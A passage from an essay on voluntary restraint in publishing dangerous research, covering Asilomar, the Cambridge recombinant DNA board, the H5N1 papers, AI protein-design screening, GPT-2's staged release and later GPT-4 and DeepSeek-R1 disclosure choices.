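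Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone observed the moratorium, which it calls the first voluntary one in the history of science. The biologists had several advantages over Szilard. Their request came from eleven leading researchers with the Academy's backing, some of whom were giving up their own experiments. The halt would probably be short, because the meeting was only months away. NIH also paid for much of the research in Europe and America, so laboratories had a reason not to defy a committee that NIH was listening to.

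### Asilomar

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Berg chose the participants. About 150 scientists came, some 90 of them American and the rest from twelve other countries, including the Soviet Union. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

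They found it hard to agree because they could not learn how dangerous the halted experiments were without running them. Each group of specialists also suspected that outsiders would impose the heaviest restrictions on its own field. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without detailed categories of risk, and Maxine Singer, another organiser, asked him what had changed in six months. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, promoted the idea that helped most, which was to use bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would matter much less.

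On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists that the public would insist on a say, and described how courts might hold them liable for an accident. In Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had started. The organisers wrote a statement overnight and presented it the next morning. A large majority agreed that the pause was over and that work should proceed with safeguards. At lunchtime Berg called for a show of hands on the whole document, and only four or five people opposed it. They included Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had also signed the 1974 letter. Cohen complained that he could not support a text whose wording he had not seen.

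The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) had as its main principle that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk. It set out four levels, from ordinary good practice in a clinical laboratory to sealed rooms with air locks and showers, and required weakened organisms for the riskier work. Participants deferred a few kinds of experiment, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. They expected to revise these rules as they learned more. *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), a post on the blog Making Science Public about the language of the conference, classes the statement as a promise because the scientists bound themselves to a course of action.

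The promise soon became a condition of funding. The day after the meeting ended, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Formal guidelines followed on 23 June 1976. In *Testimony/California State Legislature*, Singer (1977) pointed out that countries were taking these precautions although nobody had shown that the experiments could produce a hazardous organism. NIH did not loosen the rules substantially until the end of 1978.

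None of the feared hazards had appeared by 1990. Fredrickson, who had directed NIH when it issued the guidelines, thought it unfair to judge the conference by that fact or by the technique's great later benefits, since the participants could not have known about either. Given what they did know, the sacrifice was modest. The halt had delayed some experiments for about seven months, and most of those could go ahead under conditions after the conference.

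### The Cambridge review board

The public had not yet had a say. During the conference, the activist group Science for the People circulated an open letter in which it argued that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone and asked for the moratorium to continue until the public could take part. The participants never formally discussed the letter, although several of its signers were molecular biologists.

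In the summer of 1976, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned that Harvard University planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA work at P3 containment, the second highest of four levels. The city council held two hearings before overflowing audiences. At the second, on 7 July, it voted 5 to 4 for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports. It later extended the halt. The council also voted to set up a board to examine the risks.

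The City of Cambridge (1976) left the choice of members to its manager, James Sullivan, who explained his reasoning to the council in a letter. He appointed residents from different walks of life, among them a nurse, a structural engineer, a specialist in infectious diseases and a businessman who had once been mayor. He rejected a proposal to mix supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a board of scientists, because disagreement among scientists had created the city's problem and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones without a settled view. The members could hire consultants and ask Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for reports. They were asked only to decide whether P3 research might harm public health in the city.

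The board met for more than four months and heard 75 hours of testimony. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) lists NIH officials, famous advocates of the research, laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People among the witnesses. The first chairman, who was also the city's acting health commissioner, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest.

In January 1977 the board recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, provided that all P3 experiments used a weakened strain of *E. coli*. It also wanted a city committee to oversee the research, checks for organisms escaping from laboratories, and federal rules for industry, which the NIH guidelines did not cover. Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, found that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board's work. Meselson's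 one reservation was that the strain requirement would have been strict enough for the most dangerous class of experiment. According to the National Library of Medicine, the city's rules went beyond the national ones by putting laboratory technicians on the universities' safety committees and requiring safety training.

The council adopted the board's proposals unanimously in February, after Mayor Alfred Vellucci failed to get a complete ban. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that a councillor who had guided the proposals through said the city could not stop the research anyway, since scientists would only move it to basements in the next town.

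Cambridge is the clearest case of a public being asked to consent to dangerous research. An escaped organism would have reached its residents first, and their elected council had the power to refuse, which it had already used. The council decided before Harvard's laboratory was ready, so a refusal would have hurt the university but would still have come in time. The board could also hear everything, because the biologists had published their methods and their fears. Bohr and the Chicago physicists could never put their case to the public this way, and campaigners who now want a vote on superintelligent AI have not yet found an equivalent to the Cambridge process. But an epidemic would have spread beyond the city, and people in the next town had no say.

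### Who set the terms

The main complaint about this history is that scientists defined the question before anyone else could answer it. *CRISPR Democracy*, an Issues in Science and Technology essay on gene editing, argues that the Asilomar participants narrowed the discussion to the risk they understood best, the escape of an organism from a laboratory. They left biosecurity and ethics off the agenda and did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms. No participants came from developing countries. Senator Edward Kennedy complained at the time that the scientists were making public policy, "and they were making it in private."

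The essay connects these omissions with the later fights over genetically modified crops, in which activists destroyed test plots and countries restricted imports. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan makes a similar point in an editorial summarised in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025). She thinks the conference reinforced the belief that only relevant experts should guide the rules and that physical risks mattered most. Governments and farmers in poorer countries were also concerned about patents and livelihoods. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) concedes that self-regulation may protect scientists' autonomy for a while, but thinks it has ultimately led to distrust.

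The Cambridge board inherited this narrow question. Its members acknowledged in their final report that the controversy raised philosophical issues beyond their charge. Park and Thacher wanted the board to ask who would profit from genetic engineering, but thought that no citizens' committee could have moved far from a moderate position without a larger political movement behind it. But the members rejected assurances from Harvard and NIH that the national guidelines were more than adequate, and declared that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify a public risk "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks."

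The critics are right that the agenda was too narrow, but their evidence that a wider one would have changed the decisions of 1975 is weaker. The participants had to decide about experiments that were ready to begin, while engineered crops were still years away. If they had tried to settle patents, ethics and food policy first, the moratorium might have stayed in place for a long time or collapsed. Leaving those subjects out did more damage later, when the industry grew and nobody reopened the discussion. Organisers of a fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025 seem to have accepted much of the criticism. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that the meeting had more than 300 participants, including social scientists, artists and policymakers, and that its subjects included biological weapons.

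### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people but has killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. In 2011 two research groups with NIH funding reported that they had altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to stand in for humans in flu research. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted his to *Nature*. Until then scientists had not known whether the virus could acquire this ability.

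The American government sent both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee set up after the anthrax attacks of 2001. In 2005 the board had supported open publication of work that reconstructed the 1918 pandemic virus. This time it unanimously advised the journals to print the conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. In Bostrom's terms, it accepted the idea hazard and tried to contain the data hazard. Its members argued, in a statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), that governments could prepare for such a virus once they knew it was possible, and did not need the methods to do so.

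The board could only advise. In December 2011 the government passed the board's recommendation to the authors and journals. The journals agreed to consider it, but said they would print shortened papers only if some system gave the full text to people who could use it to protect public health. In January 2012 leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments. They later extended the pause, and it was still in force in November.

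In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 experts in Geneva. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that they included the two lead researchers and representatives of the American institute that had paid for the work. The group concluded that redaction was not viable and that the papers should eventually appear in full, after a review of laboratory safety and a campaign to explain the research to the public. The group was broader than one country's advisory board, but some of its members had a direct interest in publication, so Bostrom and colleagues' warning about votes limited to those able to act applies in a milder form.

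The American board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions. It now recommended unanimously that Kawaoka's paper appear in full, and voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*.

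NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority no longer believed that the papers would help anyone do harm in the near term. One author had explained that the altered virus did not kill the ferrets that caught it through the air, so it was less alarming than the board had thought. New field data also suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The majority also feared that other countries would cooperate less if they saw the United States as hiding information they needed. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper still gave direct help to an attacker. They doubted that the benefits would arrive soon, because existing surveillance could not detect a fast-spreading flu in time to stop it.

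### Why nobody received the redacted details

The board reversed its decision partly because of this new evidence, but the plan to redact the papers had already failed in practice. It depended on a list of approved readers, which nobody managed to draw up. The government described these readers as people with a "legitimate need". CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study* describes them as public health authorities and other flu researchers, who would receive the information on a need-to-know basis.

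That description covers many people in many countries. The details would have been most useful to laboratories where the virus was circulating in birds, mostly outside the United States and beyond the reach of its law. Somebody would have had to decide which institutions qualified, check their staff, send them the text securely, and punish anyone who passed it on. A short list would have kept the secret better but defeated the purpose of sharing. The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012) quotes the Geneva group on how hard it would be to set up such a system quickly, given the complexity of national and international law.

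The list could also cause diplomatic problems. In 2011 WHO's members had adopted a framework under which countries share samples of dangerous flu viruses and receive some of the benefits from research on them. A country that had supplied samples could reasonably object if an American committee decided whether its scientists were allowed to read the results.

NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) records that in March the board asked about the government's progress on a secure system and learned that officials had still not identified one. Since the journals would not print a redacted paper without such a system, the choice in practice had become full publication or none. All 18 voting members, including the dissenters, agreed that the country urgently needed a way to share sensitive results with selected people.

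The board's task was harder because the researchers had already finished the experiments and submitted the papers to journals when it first saw them. On 29 March the government announced a policy to identify research of this kind while it was still under way. The board's November report then suggested four signs that a flu result might need restricted publication: it makes a virus considerably more harmful, the danger is near, countermeasures are lacking, and a reader would need little further knowledge or equipment. Shevlane and Dafoe later proposed a framework with much the same criteria. The board did not claim that such a list would settle hard cases. It called its own assessments "informed but subjective judgments" and cited the 12-to-6 vote as evidence.

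### Managed access for AI protein design

AI tools can now design proteins, and companies that make DNA to order for laboratories use software to check the orders for dangerous sequences. *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025), published in *Science*, reported that this software could miss some hazardous proteins redesigned with AI. The team, led from Microsoft, treated the weakness much as a security researcher treats a software flaw. It told the makers of the screening software and government officials in confidence, and worked with the makers on improvements. It arranged controlled access before publishing, and published only after many of the makers had updated their software. The updated software missed fewer of these proteins but still did not catch them all.

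The journal printed the findings, but the team placed the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation based in Geneva. Researchers who want the material must state who they are, where they work and how they intend to use it. Experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that restricts use and disclosure. IBBIS sorts the material by how hazardous it is, so someone with a modest need does not receive everything. Under the arrangement, material can be released once it is no longer dangerous, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS money to keep the service running.

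This is close to what the bird flu researchers had lacked. The authors had also chosen an easier case, because the people who most needed the data were developers of screening software and a few biosecurity specialists, rather than health authorities worldwide. Even so, an outside body now decides who gets access, so the authors cannot favour friends or refuse critics. That body is not fully independent, since one of its staff co-wrote the paper and Microsoft supplied the funding. Like Lewis's signed agreements in the 1970s, the arrangement relies on approved recipients keeping their word.

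### Reporting tiers for biological evaluations

Frontier developers must also decide how much to report when they test whether new models could help someone make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of these companies, proposed an approach in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*.

The first tier is for the public. It includes the question a test was meant to answer, the general method, the background of any human participants, the main findings and the limitations. Companies would normally name the models they tested and give a harmless sample question. The second tier is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers. They would see detailed methods and interpretations, and full descriptions of how an attack might unfold, although descriptions of the very worst threats would stay mostly private.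 The third tier is for the developer and others directly responsible for safety, including national security agencies where appropriate. It covers specific weaknesses in a model, details of its training data, and private datasets. Details of a weakness could go to a wider audience once it is repaired, or after a set period such as twelve months.

Many of the experts consulted wanted companies to publish how they had enhanced a model to bring out its full abilities during a test, because a weak effort can make a capable model look harmless. The experts did not reach a consensus, so the forum put this information in the second tier and suggested that companies might publish a rough measure, such as the hours spent. Some experts also argued that a company that says its model lacks a dangerous ability should publish more of its evidence. Outsiders need to check that claim, and if it is true,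 the details give away little.

Several categories can move between tiers depending on the result. This is sensible for any single test but causes a problem over many. If companies usually name the model and publish their analysis when the results are reassuring, readers may infer from a report without those details that the results were worrying. Flerov drew a similar conclusion from missing physics papers in 1942. Developers could make this inference harder by withholding the same details every time, but the public would then learn less about harmless models too. Another weakness is that the developers wrote the tiers themselves, and under the forum's proposal each company decides whether its own bad results are too dangerous to publish, without review by an outside body like IBBIS.

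### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, which nobody could yet build. Many of the molecules in living things come in a left-handed or a right-handed form, and a mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (Adamala et al., 2024) argued that such a bacterium might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread without natural enemies. The scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells, thought it was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody create one, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, unless strong evidence showed it to be safe. Publishing their reasons, along with a long technical report, drew attention to a possible weapon, but no reader could yet make it and few careers or companies depended on it. The Berg committee, by contrast, had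 only months before the experiments it feared could begin. Scientists have since discussed possible limits at meetings in Paris and Manchester, and a UNESCO bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary moratorium. Scientists still disagree about which earlier steps to restrict, because mirror-image molecules also have uses in medicine. As of 2026, no treaty specifically forbids creating mirror life, so the restraint remains voluntary, as it was in 1974.

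## GPT-2 and staged release, 2019

AI researchers in the 2010s had nothing like the biologists' rules for dangerous work. They normally posted their papers online with the code and often the trained model, so that others could check the results and build on them. In February 2019 OpenAI, a research laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a language model that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, but withheld the full version because people might misuse it. Over the next nine months it released the model in four sizes, while other groups tried to build their own copies.

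### Why OpenAI held the model back

OpenAI had already predicted in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. That same year, some of its staff joined academics, many from Oxford and Cambridge, in writing a report on malicious uses of AI. The report asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold their findings. According to Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, no other prominent laboratory was making this argument in public.

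OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the text of 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. It could continue a few sentences of text for a page or more in the same style. It turned an opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes into a news story and invented a biologist, Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit. The model also made obvious mistakes, such as describing fires that burned under water.

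The announcement warned that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. OpenAI's staff had worried about this while experimenting with the model in 2018. A senior employee told Shevlane that when they described it to people as "deep fakes for text" and asked whether it was a problem, most were unsure. Some urged them not to release it before the American elections that November.

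The same employee gave two further reasons. OpenAI wanted to break symbolically with the habit of publishing everything. It also expected competition, because in January 2019 Google researchers had mentioned writing long, realistic articles as a possible use for a related system. OpenAI assumed Google would publish in the usual way and wanted to shape the discussion first. It showed drafts of its announcement to several people outside the company, but it had no agreement with other laboratories and did not know how soon they would build something similar.

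### Four releases in nine months

At first OpenAI published only the smallest model and promised to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted what it called a staged release, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of OpenAI's original stance. Larger models wrote more coherent text, so OpenAI hoped to learn from each release whether the next would be safe.

| 2019 | Parameters | Published with the model |
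|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report and a model-sharing agreement |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a stronger detector |

OpenAI also gave selected researchers early access to the larger models. Its four partners were Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin, and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute. They could not pass the model on or use it commercially, and had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it for publication. This was a form of prepublication review by the company whose model they were studying. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

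*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) divides potential attackers into unskilled people, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and well-resourced groups such as those working for states. Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, which it attributed to the press coverage in February, but the talk had declined by mid-May and the people involved understood little about the technology. By November, OpenAI had found no misuse and no sign that anyone was writing code to misuse the model.

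This was reassuring about the first two groups but gave little evidence about the third, since an intelligence agency would not plan an operation on a public forum. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this, and knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. For most of the nine months, OpenAI had also publicly released only the smaller versions, so their record was weak evidence about the largest.

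The Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by the models. The average scores were 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model, and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to publish the largest model. That is sensible if the previous model is already public, but a developer could use the same reasoning at every step and eventually publish a model that it would never have released all at once.

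Researchers at Middlebury trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist writing, and found that it could produce consistent propaganda for each ideology. The training also made the model's text harder for an existing detector to recognise.

### How well detectors worked

A good detector would have made release safer, because websites could have filtered out machine-written text. OpenAI's first detector was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest model but only 74% on text from the largest, where guessing would have scored 50%. The detector it released in November was right about 95% of the time on text from the largest model.

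In August OpenAI had estimated that a website would need a detector with an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. To see why, suppose that a site receives a million posts, that machines wrote 1% of them, and that the detector makes errors at the same rate on human and machine text. At 95% accuracy it catches 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 posts by people, so only 16% of the posts it flags are machine-written. At 99.9% it wrongly flags 990 posts by people, and 91% of the posts it flags are machine-written.

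OpenAI therefore wanted websites to combine its detector with human judgement and with clues from outside the text, such as how quickly somebody wrote a post or how many accounts shared an internet address. Large platforms already used such clues against spam written by people. Publishing the detector helped researchers improve it, but it also let spammers test their text against it.

### Attempts to copy GPT-2

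OpenAI said from the start that others could reproduce its work. It hoped that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. Reproducing the largest model took roughly $25,000 to $50,000 worth of computing, which a company or well-funded university could afford but most individuals could not. Google also gave researchers free use of its machines. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and any one of them could have ended the delay by publishing, as in the unilateralist's curse.

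In May a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a similar model designed to write fake news. The team withheld the largest version from the public but sent it to researchers who asked by email. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that he checked applicants by searching for their names on Google. He thought keeping such models from researchers was more dangerous than sharing them, because nobody could prepare defences without access. The team also published its training code and a detector that recognised text from Grover models 92% of the time.

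Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced on 6 June that he had replicated the 1.5-billion-parameter model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he wrote that he would release it on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. He had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money, and Google had supplied most of the computing power. He told Shevlane that he had taken OpenAI for a large company hoarding information, and that its secrecy had made the project more exciting.

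OpenAI's head of policy, Jack Clark, and two of the model's creators spoke with Leahy for an hour. They told him more about possible misuse, but he still leaned towards release. Buck Shlegeris of MIRI then argued that, although releasing GPT-2 would probably do little direct harm, the field needed to get used to caution before somebody built a dangerous system. This persuaded Leahy, who did not want to be remembered as the first person to break the norm. On 13 June he announced that he would keep the model private.

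Leahy gave up less than it first seemed by withholding his model, because it was a poor copy of GPT-2. On one standard test of word prediction, where a lower score is better, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his model 109.47. In *Addendum* he judged it no more dangerous at writing text than the smallest GPT-2, which was already public. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, praised him for inviting objections before he acted, but one participant called his decision purely symbolic. He was still giving something up, because he thought the faults would be easy to fix and that even a weak copy might save somebody else some computing.

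In August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a 1.5-billion-parameter model that scored about as well as OpenAI's on most tests. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues wrote that neither student had worked on language models before, and they valued the computing, which Google again provided, at about $50,000. They argued that withholding their model would achieve little because so many people could make a copy, and that researchers needed such models to detect machine-written text. They had adapted Grover's published code, which made their model easier to build, even though Grover's team was withholding its own largest model.

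The students had emailed GPT-2's creators for technical advice but received no reply. They did not discuss their release plan with OpenAI's policy staff, who therefore had no chance to make the argument that had persuaded Leahy. In September the software company Salesforce published a 1.6-billion-parameter model that gave users more control over the style of the text. Salesforce had consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and other groups, but not OpenAI's policy staff.

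OpenAI released its own largest model in November. It said publicly that it was completing its original plan so that the field would have a full test of staged release, but the senior employee admitted to Shevlane that the copies had contributed to the decision. Shevlane estimates that OpenAI delayed public access to a comparable model by about four to seven months, and calls the result a partial success.

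One laboratory can gain some time by withholding a model if copying it is expensive and at least some rivals cooperate. Several rivals cooperated in 2019, including Grover's developers and the company Hugging Face, although nothing obliged them to. A few months may be enough to test a model or warn potential victims, but if a harm has no remedy, the delay only postpones it.

A staged release can also fail because of a leak. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through an online service and planned to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened.

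### Openness and its critics

Most academics who studied language processing disliked OpenAI's decision. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) summarised their complaints in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*. They thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it to attract media attention. Packt Hub collected similar comments from Twitter, where Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science, and Mark Riedl said that withholding the model made it seem more impressive while preventing anyone from replicating it.

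OpenAI would have found the charge of hype hard to avoid whatever its motives. The inventor of a powerful new ability gets credit for it and is responsible for its risks, so, as Shevlane points out, warning about the risks also sounds like claiming the credit. University researchers already thought that company laboratories received too much credit. The field also progressed in small steps, so it was hard to say why this particular model had crossed a line. One researcher joked that a slight improvement on a standard test had apparently made GPT-2 dangerous.

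The complaint about exclusion had more substance. OpenAI chose its partners and negotiated with each separately, and most academics could not study the larger models. Solaiman and colleagues recognised that private sharing could disadvantage researchers with little computing power. They suggested that a common system could vet researchers once and give them access to several models. They also warned that every additional partner would raise the risk of a leak.

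The evidence from 2019 favours the critics on the immediate danger. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, defended the company by arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. But OpenAI's own monitoring found no campaign that used GPT-2, and the model was of limited use to propagandists while someone had to pick out the best results.

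OpenAI's other defence was that the field needed practice. In its announcement, OpenAI had called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. The senior employee told Shevlane that if researchers did not start changing their habits while doing so seemed like a joke, they would not be ready in five years, when it mattered. This argument does not depend on GPT-2 having been dangerous. But people who hear a warning about a model that turns out to be mostly harmless may take the next warning less seriously, and OpenAI risked this by giving the potential misuse of GPT-2 as its main reason for the decision.

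Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, traced much of the wider dispute to disagreement over how harmful misuse would be, whether withholding research would prevent it, and whether much more dangerous systems were coming soon. Leahy's change of mind fits this account, since he kept most of his original views about GPT-2 but came to give more weight to preparing for later systems. Whittlestone and Ovadya also warned that secrecy could concentrate power in a few wealthy laboratories. They wanted established procedures for publication decisions, partly so that a company could not use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep its advances to itself.

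### Reviewing AI papers for harm

The Partnership on AI began discussing publication rules with OpenAI and others in March 2019. After two years of meetings, it issued six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). It asked researchers to say more in their papers about their motives, the possible consequences and the computing power they used, and to make discussion of consequences a normal part of their work. It asked research managers to consider harms earlier in a project and praise staff who identify them. It asked conferences and journals to include consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for judging papers by their risk.

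NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences in the field, required authors in 2020 to include a statement of their work's broader impact. In 2021 it introduced a checklist covering reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and effects on society. Another leading conference, ICLR, adopted a code of ethics for its 2021 meeting. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) supported impact statements but warned that they could become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research. It recommended that researchers think about harm before they began a project, and suggested keeping a record of papers that reviewers rejected as too risky.

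These measures made authors write about harm but gave conferences little power to prevent it. Conference reviewers see a finished paper, as the American biosecurity board did with the bird flu papers in 2011. Many AI authors also post their papers online at about the time they submit them, so rejecting those papers does not take them out of circulation.

Researchers also disagreed about whether such review was their job. At the Partnership on AI's meetings, some thought the consequences of their research were not their responsibility, while others felt responsible but did not know what to do. Several of Shevlane's interviewees doubted that any restriction could work. One doctoral student compared AI with nuclear energy and said that researchers only provide tools. Shevlane concluded that a system built around publishing papers is a very insecure basis for attempts to control AI, because no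 one in it has much power over what others release.

Frontier developers have since moved further from that system. In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, through an online service and kept the weights, so it could monitor how customers used the model and change the terms. Most of the strongest models are now released this way, and when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the method as well. Other developers still publish the weights of models far more capable than GPT-2. By 2024, training a GPT-2-class model from scratch cost about $20 (Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Willison quotes Clark, by then at Anthropic, comparing the 2019 decision to trading in a financial market, where someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong.

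## GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1: withholding or publishing the method

OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months, but it explained from the start how it had built the model. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld both the weights and most of the explanation. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published both the weights and the training method of its model R1. Like OpenAI, other laboratories restricted their publications during these years. Some cited safety and some wanted to protect a lead over competitors, and outsiders often could not tell which motive mattered more.

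### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) consists mostly of test results. GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored in the bottom 10%. On multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%. OpenAI said much less about the method. It trained GPT-4, a Transformer (the usual design for language models), on public and licensed data to predict text, then adjusted the model's behaviour using human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size, the hardware, the computing power used, the makeup of the data and the details of training, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

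OpenAI also published a scientific result without the figures behind it. Its researchers trained smaller models in the same way, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing, and fitted a curve, *L* = *aC*^*b* + *c*, where *L* is the model's error in predicting text and *C* is the computing used to train it. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's error. This is useful for safety, because a developer that can forecast some of a model's abilities can prepare before training it. But OpenAI drew the graph in units that set GPT-4's computing equal to 1, so readers could not learn how much computing GPT-4 had used.

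The omissions also made the test results harder to check. If exam questions appear in a model's training data, the model can score well by reproducing memorized answers. OpenAI found that a minority of the questions were in GPT-4's training data, so it ran each exam again without them and reported the lower of the two scores. It also found that it had accidentally included part of another well-known test in the data. Outsiders had to trust these checks because they could not search the data. Kahn (2023), in a *Fortune* article on GPT-4's launch, quotes Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI, who complained that the 98-page paper disclosed nothing about the contents of the training set.

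OpenAI did publish software for testing models and a long account of GPT-4's risks, and paying customers could study how the model behaved. It also planned to show further technical details to third parties, who would advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

### What DeepSeek disclosed about R1

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long series of steps before it answers. OpenAI released a reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without publishing how to train one. Four months later, Guo, Yang and their colleagues at DeepSeek published a training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

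They began with a language model that DeepSeek had already built and gave it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics with a single correct result or code that must pass a set of tests. The model tried each problem 16 times. Correct answers earned a reward, and training then made the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. The strength of this push depends on how an attempt compares with the others in its group:

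*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

Here *r* is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation come from all 16 rewards. If four attempts are right and score 1 point each, and the other twelve score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets a push of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. This method needs no human-written solutions, and it doesn't need the second neural network that an older method required to estimate how well the first is doing.

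This training alone raised the score of an experimental version, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 American mathematics competition. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek alternated this training with training on selected examples, and it published the order of the stages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey later updated, describes the whole sequence for other researchers, including a stage with about 800,000 examples. DeepSeek also released several smaller models, trained on R1's output, that people could run on cheaper machines.

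DeepSeek did not release R1's training data, and its January paper did not give the cost. Guo, Yang and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in *Nature* in September 2025. This version gave the cost as $294,000 and the hardware as 512 Nvidia chips, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. The $294,000 covers only training R1 from an existing language model. DeepSeek had spent about $6 million on that earlier model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

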